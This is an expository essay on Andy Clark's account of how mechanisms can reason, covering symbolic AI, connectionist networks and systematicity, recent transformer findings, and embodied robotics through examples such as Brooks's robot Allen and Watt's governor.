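# Andy Clark on Artificial Intelligence and Reason: Representation, Embodiment and the Extended Mind

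## How could a machine reason? The question Clark starts from

Andy Clark is a philosopher at the University of Sussex who works on cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers. Since the 1980s, he has taken several approaches to the problem of how a physical mechanism, such as a brain or a computer, could think sensibly. *Artificial intelligence and the many faces of reason* (Clark, 2003), a chapter in a philosophy handbook, asks how rational thought is mechanically possible. Clark calls this question the place where artificial intelligence (AI) meets the philosophy of mind. Philosophers had asked for centuries how matter could act for reasons, and AI researchers proposed to build a machine that did, which would show at least one way it could happen.

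The chapter is about human rationality. Clark uses programs, neural networks and robots as models of how people reason. He does not set out to judge whether any AI system reasons, so any implications for AI systems need a separate argument. Clark's 2001 paper *Reasons, robots and the extended mind* had already described the wider project as a radical revision of "our image of human rationality". The 2003 chapter revises that image by arguing that no single mechanism produces human reasoning. Clark begins with rule-based symbol manipulation, which was early AI's whole account of reasoning. He then adds pattern completion in neural networks, bodily action, internal stand-ins for absent things, emotion, the search for relevant knowledge, and simple shortcuts.

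The chapter falls about midway through Clark's career. He wrote about neural networks in *Microcognition* (1989) and *Associative Engines* (1993), then turned to the body and its surroundings in *Being There* (1997) and to notebooks and other tools in "The Extended Mind" (1998), a short paper with the philosopher David Chalmers. Menary (2010) reprinted that paper in *The Extended Mind* with later replies, including one by Clark. Clark returned to bodies and tools at book length in *Supersizing the Mind* (2008). *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016) and *The Experience Machine* (2023) are about the brain as an organ of prediction.

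### What needs explaining

Clark wants to explain what he calls semantic good behaviour, which is any behaviour that looks as if the system knows what it is doing. Examples include a student drawing a valid conclusion from two premises and a robot stepping sideways to regain its balance after a shove. Clark's working definition of rationality is narrower. He defines it as reason-governed behaviour, meaning behaviour that is guided by reasons or at least sensitive to them. A woman who takes an umbrella because she thinks it is raining has a reason for doing so, but most people would hesitate to say that the robot had a reason for its sidestep, even though the step suited its situation.

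Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, an introduction to cognitive science from which Clark quotes, gives the classic reason why reasoning is hard to explain mechanically. Particles obey the laws of physics without effort or exception, whereas people often have to work at being reasonable, and fail. Worse, whether someone has applied a rule of reasoning correctly depends on what their thoughts mean, and meaning is not among the properties that physicists measure. So it looks as though someone inside the head must read the thoughts, understand them and direct them according to the rules. Philosophers call this inner person a homunculus, Latin for "little man". But the homunculus would itself have to think, so a theory that relies on one leaves thinking unexplained.

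The answer Clark starts from needs a few definitions. An internal representation is an inner state that stands for something and guides behaviour because it stands for that thing. If Mary walks to the refrigerator because some state of her brain stands for orange juice being in there, that state is a representation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Michael Rescorla defines a mental representation as a mental item with semantic properties, such as a meaning or a condition under which it is true. A symbol is a representation that works like a word. Its shape need not resemble what it stands for, and it combines with other symbols into larger expressions. Some representations don't work this way. The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats navigate by inner maps, and a map seems to have no part that means "not" or "if". Computation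 here means transforming symbols step by step, using rules that refer only to the symbols' shapes. "Shape" covers any physical difference a mechanism can react to, whether in ink, voltage or the firing of nerve cells.

### Form doing duty for meaning

Clark's core idea is that form can stand in for meaning. Logicians discovered this first, and Haugeland explains their discovery with peg solitaire, a board game in which the player jumps one peg over its neighbour into an empty hole and removes the jumped peg. The game consists of tokens, a starting position and a list of legal moves, and nothing outside the board affects it. Each peg is definitely in a hole or definitely not, and a player can check in a finite number of steps whether a move is legal. Marbles would work as well as pegs. Haugeland calls anything of this sort a formal system, and he counts algebra and logic as formal systems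 in exactly the same sense. The one difference is that people can also give meanings to the tokens of algebra and logic. Philosophers call the tokens' shapes and the rules for moving them syntax, and the meanings semantics.

Here is the smallest useful example. Suppose two lines are already on the page:

- A or B
- not B

If one line has the form "[first part] or [second part]" and another consists of "not" followed by an exact copy of the second part, the rule is to write the first part on a new line. Given "A or B" and "not B", anyone who follows the rule writes "A". The result is the same whether A is "the keys are in the coat" and B is "the keys are in the car" or both are about whales, and a person could follow the rule perfectly without knowing what either sentence means.

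Yet the rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If B is true, the premise "not B" is false. If A and B are both false, the premise "A or B" is false. Both premises are true only when A is true and B is false, and then the conclusion, A, is true too. Logicians call such a rule truth-preserving. Someone who starts from truths and applies only such rules will write down only truths, without considering what any line is about. Haugeland's slogan for this is that if you "take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself".

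So far a person is still doing the moving. In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing removed the need for that person by describing a very simple abstract machine. In Haugeland's version, a Turing machine has an unlimited row of storage bins, a finite number of execution units, and an indicator that picks out one active unit, one bin to read from and one to write to. At each step, the active unit reads the token in the first bin, and its built-in rule determines which token it places in the second and how it resets the indicator. For the inference above, such a machine would compare the marks after "not" with the marks after "or", one pair at a time, and if every pair matched, it would copy out the marks before "or". No step requires understanding, so the machine doesn't need a homunculus.

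Turing also proved that a universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given the right program. An ordinary digital computer is a universal machine with limited memory. If, as is widely assumed, a Turing machine can carry out any purely formal routine, then a single universal machine can carry out every kind of reasoning that can be reduced to rules about shape. Haugeland borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "semantic engine" for a machine that moves tokens by shape while the tokens, suitably interpreted, keep making sense.

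### Thoughts as sentences

There is still a gap between a machine that proves theorems and a person who decides to take an umbrella. The philosopher Jerry Fodor connected the two in *The Language of Thought* (1975). According to the philosopher John Collins, Fodor held that Turing was the only person who had ever had a good idea about cognition. Fodor himself proposed that thoughts are sentence-like symbols in the brain. This idea is old, and William of Ockham had worked it out in some detail around 1323, but Fodor could add a kind of machine that runs on sentences.

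On this theory, to believe that it is raining is to have an inner sentence that means "it is raining", and to have it in the right role. Philosophers call that role the "belief box", a placeholder for whatever psychologists eventually discover about how beliefs affect inference and behaviour. Desires have their own box. Fodor's umbrella case runs roughly as follows. The woman's belief box contains "it is raining" and "if it is raining and I take the umbrella, I stay dry". Her desire box contains "I stay dry". When a sentence in her desire box matches the last part of an "if" sentence in her belief box, and the belief box also contains the condition about the weather, her brain turns the remaining part, "I take the umbrella", into an intention. The intention moves her arm. Each step is a physical event that depends on the shape of an inner sentence. Given what the sentences mean, the steps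 are also a piece of reasoning: she takes the umbrella because it is raining and she wants to stay dry. Clark's chapter begins with this Turing-Fodor account.

Dennett raised an early difficulty. A programmer had told him that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful for predicting the program's play, but no line of the code stated such a belief. If a chess program can act on a belief that appears nowhere inside it, perhaps people can too. Fodor replied, as Rescorla reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by distinguishing representations from the rules that operate on them. The program has explicit symbols for the positions of the pieces, while a habit such as bringing the queen out early may simply be how the machinery runs. Similarly, few people who infer "A" from "A or B" and "not B" consult a statement of the rule first.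 The reply seems fair, but it limits the theory to mental states that take part in a process as explicit inner sentences. Psychologists still have to find out how much of human thinking involves such states.

John Searle's deeper objection is that syntax is not by itself sufficient for semantics (Searle 2002). He imagined carrying out by hand every step of a program for understanding Chinese, and pointed out that he could do so without understanding a word of the language. Haugeland calls arguments of this type "hollow shell" arguments, because those who make them accept that the machine might behave perfectly but deny that anything is going on inside. Clark took the objection seriously, and suggested in *Microcognition* that programs like the one Searle imagined describe the mind too coarsely. A much finer formal description, at the level of many simple interacting units, might capture what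 they miss. But semantic good behaviour is a matter of how a system behaves, so one can explain how a mechanism produces it without first settling whether Searle is right.

The umbrella example shows a different weakness. Inferring "A" from "A or B" and "not B" cannot go wrong, but the inference to taking an umbrella can, since the wind may be too strong or a taxi may be waiting. People, Haugeland writes, are "both less and much more than automatic truth-preservers". For reasoning outside logic and mathematics, he replaces truth-preservation with a looser standard, making sense. A system meets this standard if, among other things, it draws obvious consequences, removes its own contradictions, reports what is in front of it and answers the question asked. He admits that nobody has defined making sense precisely, and he counts this among the deepest problems in cognitive science. Fodor himself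 came to doubt that his model covers all of thought.

### Programs built on the idea

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had been writing problem-solving programs since the 1950s, turned the picture into a hypothesis about AI in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They define a physical symbol system as a machine that holds expressions built from symbols, which are physical patterns, and that can create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. This is a modest notion of meaning that an engineer can check for. Their hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Clark and others call the research programme that grew around this hypothesis classical, or symbolic, AI.

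Newell and Simon insisted that this was an empirical claim and could turn out false. Their evidence for sufficiency was scores of programs that solved puzzles, played games or drew up schedules. They supported necessity with models of human problem solving, such as the General Problem Solver, many of whose mechanisms came from records of people thinking aloud while solving problems. They also argued that no rival theory was specific enough to compete. That was reasonable in 1975, but it held for only about ten years, until neural networks gave psychologists a rival they could program.

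A system that has symbols still needs a way to choose which of them to move next. Newell and Simon proposed search, in which the system generates possible solutions and tests them, guided by rules of thumb. Haugeland's figures for chess show why the guidance is needed. With thirty-odd legal moves at each turn, looking five full moves ahead means considering about a quadrillion possibilities. If the program could narrow each choice to the three moves worth considering, there would be only 59,049.

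Roger Schank of Yale wanted programs to follow ordinary stories, which lack the fixed rules of chess and leave most of what matters unsaid. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) describes a program called SAM that relied on scripts, which are standard sequences of events in familiar settings. Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* prints a script for restaurants, written in a small language of basic actions: PTRANS for going somewhere, ATRANS for handing something over, INGEST for eating. The customer goes in, finds a table, sits down, orders, eats, tips the waitress, pays the cashier and leaves.

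Schank's sample story begins with John going into a restaurant. He orders a hamburger and finds it tasteless. The first sentence matches the opening line of the script. The second matches the end of the ordering scene and the end of the eating scene, and adds a fact about how the meal turned out. The program assumes the rest of the script, so the finished representation includes John sitting down, which the story never mentions. John then asks the waitress to yell at the chef. The restaurant script doesn't cover this, so the program needs a separate script for complaints. Certain words activate the restaurant script, but only in the right context. A sentence about a delivery of fuel oil to the restaurant should not activate it.

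Filling in the unsaid parts of a story is a useful kind of semantic good behaviour, and this design produces it entirely by matching symbols against a list that a person wrote beforehand. Schank knew that such lists would not cover some stories. In his second story, John wants to become chief supervisor at the plant and goes to get some arsenic. Readers see the point at once, but Schank thought it unreasonable to suppose that they have a script for becoming a supervisor. He proposed that they instead draw on general knowledge of goals, in this case power, and of the plans people use to pursue them. The plans for power looked too complicated a starting point, so he worked out the theory for a hungry bear in a forest.

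## Reasoning as pattern completion in neural networks

Schank's programs could use only the knowledge that someone had typed into them, whereas connectionists wanted machines to extract knowledge from examples. Connectionists explain thought as transformations of activity patterns in networks of simple weighted units, and they had working programs by the mid-1980s. Clark took up the idea early and enthusiastically. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of *Associative Engines*, reports that Clark called himself a "Neural Romantic", and adds that his affection was for artificial nets, not biological brains. In the 2003 chapter, Clark uses these networks to give a second mechanical account of reason, one that needs no inner sentences.

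### From symptoms to a diagnosis

Clark's example is the diagnosis of measles. A network receives the symptoms as a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. Suppose that five input units stand for fever, cough, red eyes, a blotchy rash and itchy blisters. A child with everything except the blisters then gives the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). Each input unit connects to an output unit for measles, and each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly activity in the first unit raises or lowers activity in the second. If the weights are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and −2, the measles unit receives

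0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + 0 = 3.5

and if its threshold is 2, it switches on. A chickenpox unit with weights 0.5, 0, 0, 0 and 3 receives only 0.5 and stays off. The output vector is therefore (1, 0): measles, not chickenpox. A child without the cough still gives the measles unit 3, which is enough. The network has gone from part of a familiar pattern to the whole of it, which is why people call this pattern completion.

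Useful networks have far more units, including "hidden" layers between input and output that respond to combinations of symptoms. Training sets the weights, usually starting from random values. The network produces a diagnosis for a past patient, and an algorithm, most commonly backpropagation, compares it with the correct one, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. After training on many patients, the network gives mostly correct diagnoses, often for new patients too.

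Such a network has mainly learned what typical cases look like. Barceló (2009), in *Visual and Non-Visual Analysis in Archaeology*, citing Clark among others, describes a network as a statistical classifier that extracts the central tendency of its examples. If the activity levels of the hidden units are treated as coordinates, each patient is a point in a space. Training moves the points for measles patients closer together and the other points away from them. The middle of the measles cluster is the prototype, which may not match any real patient exactly. The network classifies a new patient as a measles case if the new point is close enough to the prototype. It contains no statement such as "if there is fever and a blotchy rash, diagnose measles". It does follow rules for multiplying and adding, but those rules would be the same if it sorted sonar echoes.

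The weights that pick out measles also help to pick out chickenpox. Clark calls this superposed storage, and it is one of three features that he thought made these networks worth having. Another is sensitivity to context. Stich describes two of Clark's examples. Paul Smolensky's network for scenes involving coffee has no single pattern for coffee, because each version carries traces of its scene. Jeffrey Elman's network predicts the next word in a sentence, and every occurrence of a word gets its own internal representation, which depends on the words before it. (Today's language models begin their training on much the same task.)

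The third feature is that learning can create new representations. On Fodor's account, a learner has a fixed stock of innate concepts, combines them into hypotheses such as "green and square", and tests these against the evidence, so it can never learn a concept it could not already express. A network with random weights has no such stock. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark took such networks as proof that learning can go beyond the learner's original means of expression, though he accepted that the most popular training algorithms were biologically implausible.

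### Good judgement without an argument

The measles network meets the weaker half of Clark's definition of rationality, because it is sensitive to reasons. A blotchy rash is a reason to diagnose measles and blisters are a reason not to, and the network's output changes accordingly. An experienced doctor may also recognise measles at a glance and put together an argument only when a student asks for one. Clark points out that a mechanism with no argument in it can produce the same well-founded judgement, so we need not conclude, as a follower of Fodor could, that the doctor went through the argument unconsciously and very fast.

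*Dealing in Futures* argues that we can report a doctor's belief with the sentence "the child has measles" without supposing that there are sentences in the doctor's head. People also use sentences to describe geology and cooking, and they don't suppose that there are sentences in the rocks or the soup. Clark discusses the philosopher Paul Churchland's example of a network that tells mines from rocks. He agrees that the network is too limited to really believe that something is a mine. But a rule-based device that could do nothing else would be just as limited, so the network's lack of inner sentences can't be the reason. For Clark, to say that someone believes something is to place that person in a web of possible actions and responses, which many different inner networks may support together. By this standard, the measles network is sensitive to reasons only in a thin sense. For example,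 it cannot take into account whether the child has been abroad unless a designer has given it a unit for that.

Clark contrasts the two approaches by the kinds of thinking that each explains most naturally. Classical AI is suited to chains of thought in which each step follows from the form of the last, as in a proof or in Fodor's umbrella case, while connectionism is suited to fast, fluent judgements, such as recognising a face or a disease, and to much of skilled movement. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the most influential attack on connectionism, say at the outset that both camps postulate mental states that represent. The camps disagree about whether those states have parts that combine as words do.

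Stich was not satisfied with this common ground. Because training changes a network gradually, he asked when the network starts to represent anything and what would count as misrepresenting. He complained that *Associative Engines* used the word "representation" in almost every chapter without defining it. *Dealing in Futures* gives part of an answer, which Clark takes from Paul and Patricia Churchland. A state has "calibrational" content if it repeatedly and reliably indicates some feature, as a certain height of red alcohol in a thermometer indicates 0 °C. On that view, an active measles unit represents measles, and it misrepresents when some other rash activates it. Representation still has no sharp beginning, since reliability comes in degrees. That is awkward for anyone who uses the term in Fodor's sense, but it does little harm to an account of diagnosis.

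Stich also doubted that recognising patterns was a special strength of connectionist networks. He cites the philosophers Brian McLaughlin and Ted Warfield, who had found symbol-processing programs that learned to recognise patterns about as accurately as networks did, and much faster. Stich thought it scandalous that connectionists ignored this work. His criticism was fair in 1994, but since about 2012 large networks trained by backpropagation have overtaken the alternatives at recognising images and speech. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science* (2024) treats deep learning, the current work with many-layered networks, as connectionism's coming of age.

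### Regularities that the data hide

In "Trading Spaces" (1997), Clark and the computer scientist Chris Thornton are pessimistic about how often learning will find the new representations a problem needs. They distinguish two kinds of regularity. A type-1 regularity is visible in the statistics of the input as it stands. For example, children with a blotchy rash have measles more often than children without one, and a learner can find this out by counting. A type-2 regularity concerns how the input values relate to one another, and it becomes visible only after the learner has recoded them. In symbols, a type-1 regularity shows in P(y | x), the probability of an output y given some input value x. A type-2 regularity shows only in P(y | g(x)), where g is a function that computes a relation among the inputs.

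Their purest example is parity, the task of saying whether a string of bits (zeros and ones) contains an odd number of ones. Of the eight possible three-bit strings, the answer is "odd" for 001, 010, 100 and 111, and "even" for the other four. If a learner knows only that the first bit is 1, the remaining candidates are 100, 101, 110 and 111. Two are odd and two are even, so the chance of "odd" is still 50 per cent. If it also knows that the second bit is 0, the candidates are 100, which is odd, and 101, which is even, so the chance is unchanged. The same holds for any single bit and any pair. The learner needs all three bits to determine the answer, and if it uses them without recoding, it has merely memorised a list of eight cases.

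Recoding each string as the number of ones in it turns the type-2 problem into a type-1 problem, because a count of 1 or 3 always means "odd" and a count of 0 or 2 always means "even". But Clark and Thornton point out that there are infinitely many possible recodings, and conclude that a learner with no hint about where to look cannot, in general, expect to find the right one by search.

Parity is especially hard for learners that rely on similarity. Changing any one bit of a string changes its parity, so the strings most like 111 (011, 101 and 110) all have an even number of 1s, while 111 has an odd number. If 111 is left out of training, a network that judges it by its nearest neighbours will get it wrong. Backpropagation networks can learn parity when they see every string, but Clark and Thornton reported that the networks failed to generalise to strings left out of training.

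In a more lifelike example, Clark and Thornton tried to train a simulated robot to approach small objects and avoid large ones, using sensors that registered only how near things were in several directions. A small object close by can fill as many directions as a large one farther away, so size has to be worked out from apparent width and distance together, not from any single sensor reading. The standard learning methods they tried did poorly. Animals solve problems like this all the time. To explain how, Clark and Thornton proposed that learners solve simple type-1 problems first and use the resulting representations as input for harder ones.

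Elman's work was their best support for this. His network failed to learn a small artificial grammar when he trained it on simple and complex sentences together, but succeeded when he began with simple ones, or when he limited its memory of earlier words and gradually extended it. Stich doubted that this showed much about how children learn, because backpropagation is so unlike learning in a brain. A more serious challenge came in 1999, when the psychologists Douglas Rohde and David Plaut trained similar networks and found no advantage in starting small.

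In a commentary on "Trading Spaces", the psychologist Nick Chater argued that the distinction between the two types was not well defined, since some trivial functions belonged to neither. In *Parity still isn't a generalisation problem* (1998), the engineer Robert Damper argued that we can learn nothing about backpropagation in particular, or learning in general, from failures on parity, because every learning algorithm has its own pattern of failure. The seven other strings do not by themselves determine the answer for the missing one. But Clark and Thornton were writing about any learner that starts without a hint, so showing that backpropagation is not a special case does little to weaken their argument. Damper's objection does mean that parity cannot show how common type-2 problems are in ordinary life, for which the robot is better evidence.

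### Whoever can think aRb can think bRa

Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had raised a different difficulty. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. More generally, anyone who can think aRb (that a stands in relation R to b) can also think bRa. They called this the systematicity of thought and held that a theory of the mind's basic design should explain it.

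Classical theories can explain why thought is systematic. If the thought aRb is an inner sentence made of the symbols a, R and b, then a mind that can build it already has all the parts of bRa, and the rules for combining them. The parts also keep their meanings when they are rearranged. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* explains that the content of "Mary loves John" must depend on the content of "loves", and not on that of some unrelated word. Networks in general need not work this way. One unit might switch on for "John loves the girl" and another for "the girl loves John", and an engineer could remove the second without affecting the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that a network can be systematic, but it can just as easily not be.

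McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionists cannot explain systematicity, their theory of the mind's architecture is inadequate. If they explain it by building a language of thought out of units and weights, they have shown how Fodor's theory might run on a brain but have not replaced it.

Smolensky tried to escape between the two. He gave each item a vector and each role in a thought a vector too, multiplied the two together, and added up the results:

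aRb = a⊗r₁ + R⊗r₂ + b⊗r₃

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ stand for the roles of first item, relation and second item, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Exchanging a and b gives bRa. The whole thought is a single pattern of activity, with its parts superposed. If the role vectors are at right angles to one another and of length one, multiplying this pattern by r₁ recovers whatever filled the first role. Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts, unlike written symbols, are not physically present as separate pieces and so cannot cause anything. This seems too strict, since a process that recovers a part from the pattern can then use it. Their other objection, that a network need not encode its thoughts in Smolensky's way, is harder to meet.

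Clark replied that systematicity may be acquired. Stich quotes his suggestion that it arises from a basic connectionist architecture combined with development, including "the effects of learning a systematic public language". A child who has mastered English can say both sentences, and perhaps thinks both for that reason. Fodor and Pylyshyn had anticipated something like this and answered that animals without language seem to be systematic too. Clark admitted that he had only shown how networks might acquire systematicity, and that "a 'might' is not a proof". He also noted that Fodor had no classical explanation of how people bring everything they know to bear on a belief, a task for which Clark thought networks were especially well suited. He called the contest at best a standoff.

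### The evidence from present networks

In those years the argument was about what networks of a few hundred units might do if they were larger, which researchers can now test. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. As with parity, which is addition modulo 2, either number alone leaves every answer equally likely. The network at first memorised the 30 per cent of possible pairs used in training and failed on the rest, but after much longer training it got nearly all of the rest right. Nanda and colleagues found that it now represented the numbers as angles, which turns addition into rotation. Ordinary training had produced a type-2 recoding that nobody had supplied. Clark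 and Thornton never said that this was impossible, but their argument would not have led anyone to expect it.

Their pessimism is better justified for long strings of bits. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki (2025), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a version of parity in which only some of the bits count and the learner must discover which. They proved that ordinary training needs a very large number of steps if the training data contain only inputs and final answers. If the data also include the parities of smaller groups of bits, a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update. These intermediate answers, which the trainer supplies, break one long relation into many short ones, much as Clark and Thornton recommended. Kim and Suzuki also showed that the network can learn efficiently while generating the intermediate steps itself, provided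 it can use extra data to check them.

Older results on systematicity favoured Fodor and Pylyshyn. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, to turn commands into actions. The networks learned "walk", "walk twice" and many similar commands, but met "jump" only on its own. They were right about 1 per cent of the time on new commands containing "jump", such as "jump twice". In 2023 the same researchers trained a standard transformer on a long series of small artificial languages whose words kept changing meaning. This training enabled it to combine the words of a new language about as well as human volunteers, who were right roughly four times in five.

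Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) that even special training may be unnecessary. Standard networks learned to handle new combinations of familiar parts when the networks and their training sets were large enough and the training examples covered the range of possible tasks well. When a network succeeded, the researchers could recover the parts of the task from a simple weighted sum of its hidden activity. This looks more like Smolensky's picture than Fodor's, but it does not settle McLaughlin's dilemma, because the network may not use the parts that an observer can recover.

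So networks can be systematic, and Clark was right that training could make them so. *The Systematicity Challenge, Symbols, and Emergence in Connectionist Networks* uses the example of a rug under a chair and a chair under a rug, and current models have no trouble with either. Fodor and Pylyshyn, however, wanted a reason why minds must be systematic, and a result that depends on good coverage in the training data doesn't give one. Whether human systematicity needs such an explanation depends on how systematic people really are and how they become so. Language models offer little help with that question because they learn from far more text than any child hears.

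Language models have had trouble with a related task, retrieving a fact in the opposite direction from the one in which they learned it. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. A model with both names in its prompt can usually state the relation in either direction, so this is not quite a failure to think bRa. Boshi Wang and Huan Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the failure partly to transformers representing the same person differently as the subject of a fact and as its object. Clark had counted such sensitivity to context among the attractions of neural networks.

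## Robots and animals that act without a model of the world

The measles network has no body. It receives a list of numbers, and its task ends when the right output unit switches on. In *Being There*, Clark turned to systems that have to move, and in a 2003 chapter he counted bodily action among the sources of semantic good behaviour. The animals and robots that impressed him behave sensibly with very little internal machinery, because their bodies and surroundings do much of what a psychologist might have credited to the brain. Philosophers call this view embodied, embedded cognition.

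The simplest example is a fly, which can take off without its brain sending the wings a command to flap. The fly jumps, sensors in its feet register the loss of contact with the surface, and that signal starts the wings. The wings stop when the feet touch something again. No part of the fly has to represent that it is in the air. Fruit flies can also take off in an emergency using a pair of giant nerve fibres that set off the leg and wing muscles almost together, and this doesn't require a model of the world either.

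### Brooks's layers

Robot builders had started with machines that relied on a model of the world. Around 1970, engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot that photographed its surroundings, turned the picture into sentences in a logical language, used those sentences to plan and only then moved. It was very slow and needed specially prepared rooms with plain walls and large painted blocks.

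In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a robot called Allen that had no model of the world. Allen had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers of control. The bottom layer, "avoid", treated each nearby object as a force pushing the robot away, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined force. The "wander" layer chose a new random heading every ten seconds or so. The "explore" layer looked for a distant open space and steered towards it.

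Each layer ran all the time and had its own connection to the sensors. A higher layer could replace a signal in a lower one with its own, which is why Brooks called the design the subsumption architecture. Suppose Allen is heading for the far end of a corridor and someone steps in front of it. The explore layer keeps steering toward the far end, the avoid layer adds a push to one side, and Allen goes round the person. No component locates the person on a map or plans a detour. If the explore layer breaks down, the robot still wanders without hitting anything. Allen did have a little memory, because the explore layer kept track of how far the lower layers had pushed the robot off course.

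In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), Brooks concluded that it is "better to use the world as its own model". If a robot looks at the room again instead of storing a map of it, it has no map to correct when someone moves a chair.

### A cricket's ears

A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards a male's song. *The minds of insects* (Webb, 2019), a chapter in a book about Clark's philosophy, describes how the cricket's body combines what seem to be two steps, recognising the song of her own species by its pitch and rhythm and working out where it is coming from.

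The cricket's ears are on its front legs, and an air-filled tube connects them, so sound reaches each eardrum twice, once from outside and once through the tube. The two sounds reinforce each other on the side nearer the male and partly cancel on the far side. This works well only for sounds of a certain wavelength, and the tube is the right length for the male's song. A sound of the wrong pitch gives the cricket little sense of direction, so she doesn't need a separate filter to reject it.

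The cricket likewise needs no separate mechanism to recognise the song's rhythm. The nerve cells on the louder side fire slightly earlier, and the cricket turns towards whichever side fires first. The comparison depends on sounds having clear starts, which the right song supplies at the right rate. A single model neuron can make the comparison. Webb and other roboticists built a wheeled robot on these principles that tracked cricket song. Clark, whom Webb quotes, doubted that it used "anything worth calling internal representations". He also pointed out that its solution is efficient because it is so specialised. The same ears would be a poor starting point for a robot that had to recognise speech.

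### A leg with two attractors

Clark's next example is easier to follow with some terms from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's state changes over time. The state is a list of the numbers that describe the system at a given moment, such as a pendulum's angle and speed. The state space is the set of all possible states, and a trajectory is the system's path through it. An attractor is a state or cycle of states towards which nearby trajectories lead. For example, a pendulum with friction ends up hanging still wherever it starts. A bifurcation occurs when a gradual change in some outside quantity makes an attractor appear or disappear.

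A single equation shows how a bifurcation could move a leg:

dx/dt = x − x³ + s

Here x is the activity of a controller and s is a signal from a sensor that measures the angle of the leg. A positive x lifts the foot and swings the leg forward, while a negative x puts the foot down and pushes backward. When s is 0, the equation has attractors at x = 1 and x = −1. If x starts near −1, the leg pushes backward and s rises. Once s passes about 0.385, the negative attractor disappears, so x climbs to the positive one and the leg swings forward. This lowers s. Below about −0.385 the positive attractor disappears, so x falls back to the negative one, and the leg keeps stepping as long as the loop is intact.

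The computer scientist Randall Beer found this kind of mechanism in a controller that nobody had designed. In the early 1990s, he and John Gallagher simulated a six-legged insect with a network of five units for each leg. They began with random weights, kept the insects that walked farthest, varied them slightly and repeated this for many generations. When Beer analysed one successful network, he found that it switched between two attractors, one for standing and one for swinging, as the angle of the leg changed. If the leg was held still, the network settled into one attractor and stayed there, so the walking rhythm depended on both the network and the leg. When Beer and Gallagher switched the sensors off during evolution, they got networks that produced the rhythm on their own.

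### Watt's governor and the arm that represents nothing

In "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder used an eighteenth-century device, the centrifugal governor, to show how thinking might work without computation. Cotton mills needed steam engines that ran at a steady speed, but the speed changed with the steam pressure and the number of machines running. To keep it steady, someone or something had to keep adjusting the throttle valve.

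Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, sets out van Gelder's computational solution, which runs as follows:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure needed, calculate the valve adjustment that would produce it, and make the adjustment.
4. Go back to step 1.

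A device that followed these instructions would need a speedometer, a pressure gauge, parts to do the calculations and an executive to run them in order. The parts would exchange symbols for speed and pressure.

James Watt's governor has none of this. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle, and two hinged arms with heavy balls on their ends hang from the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms closes the valve a little. When the engine slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens. Van Gelder gives the arm's motion as

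d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt)

The angle θ is measured from the vertical, and the left side is its acceleration. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the spinning, where ω is the speed of the engine, n is the gear ratio, and nω is therefore the speed of the spindle. The second term is the pull of gravity back towards the vertical, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length of the arm. The third term is friction in the hinges, which always opposes the motion, where r is a friction constant and dθ/dt is how fast the angle is changing. Without enough friction, the arms overshoot and the engine repeatedly surges and slows, a fault that nineteenth-century engineers called hunting.

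At a steady spindle speed, the arms settle at the angle where the first two terms balance, given by cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). For arms half a metre long, that angle is about 60 degrees at one turn per second and about 39 degrees at 0.8 turns per second. Below roughly 0.7 turns per second, no such balance is possible and the arms hang straight down, a change that is also a bifurcation.

*Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) gives the engine's equation as I(dω/dt) = k cos θ − G, where I is the flywheel's resistance to changes of speed, k relates the height of the balls to the engine's turning force, and G is the load. The engine's speed, ω, also appears in the equation for the arms, and the angle of the arms, θ, appears in the equation for the engine. Van Gelder calls such systems coupled, because the state of each continuously determines how the other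 changes. The equations also show that the governor is imperfect, since a load 10 per cent heavier leaves the arms lower and the engine running about 5 per cent slower.

Coupling also affects the timing of Watt's governor, which does not work in steps. An algorithm fixes the order of its steps but not how long they take, so a computational governor could in principle follow its instructions correctly and still adjust the valve far too late.

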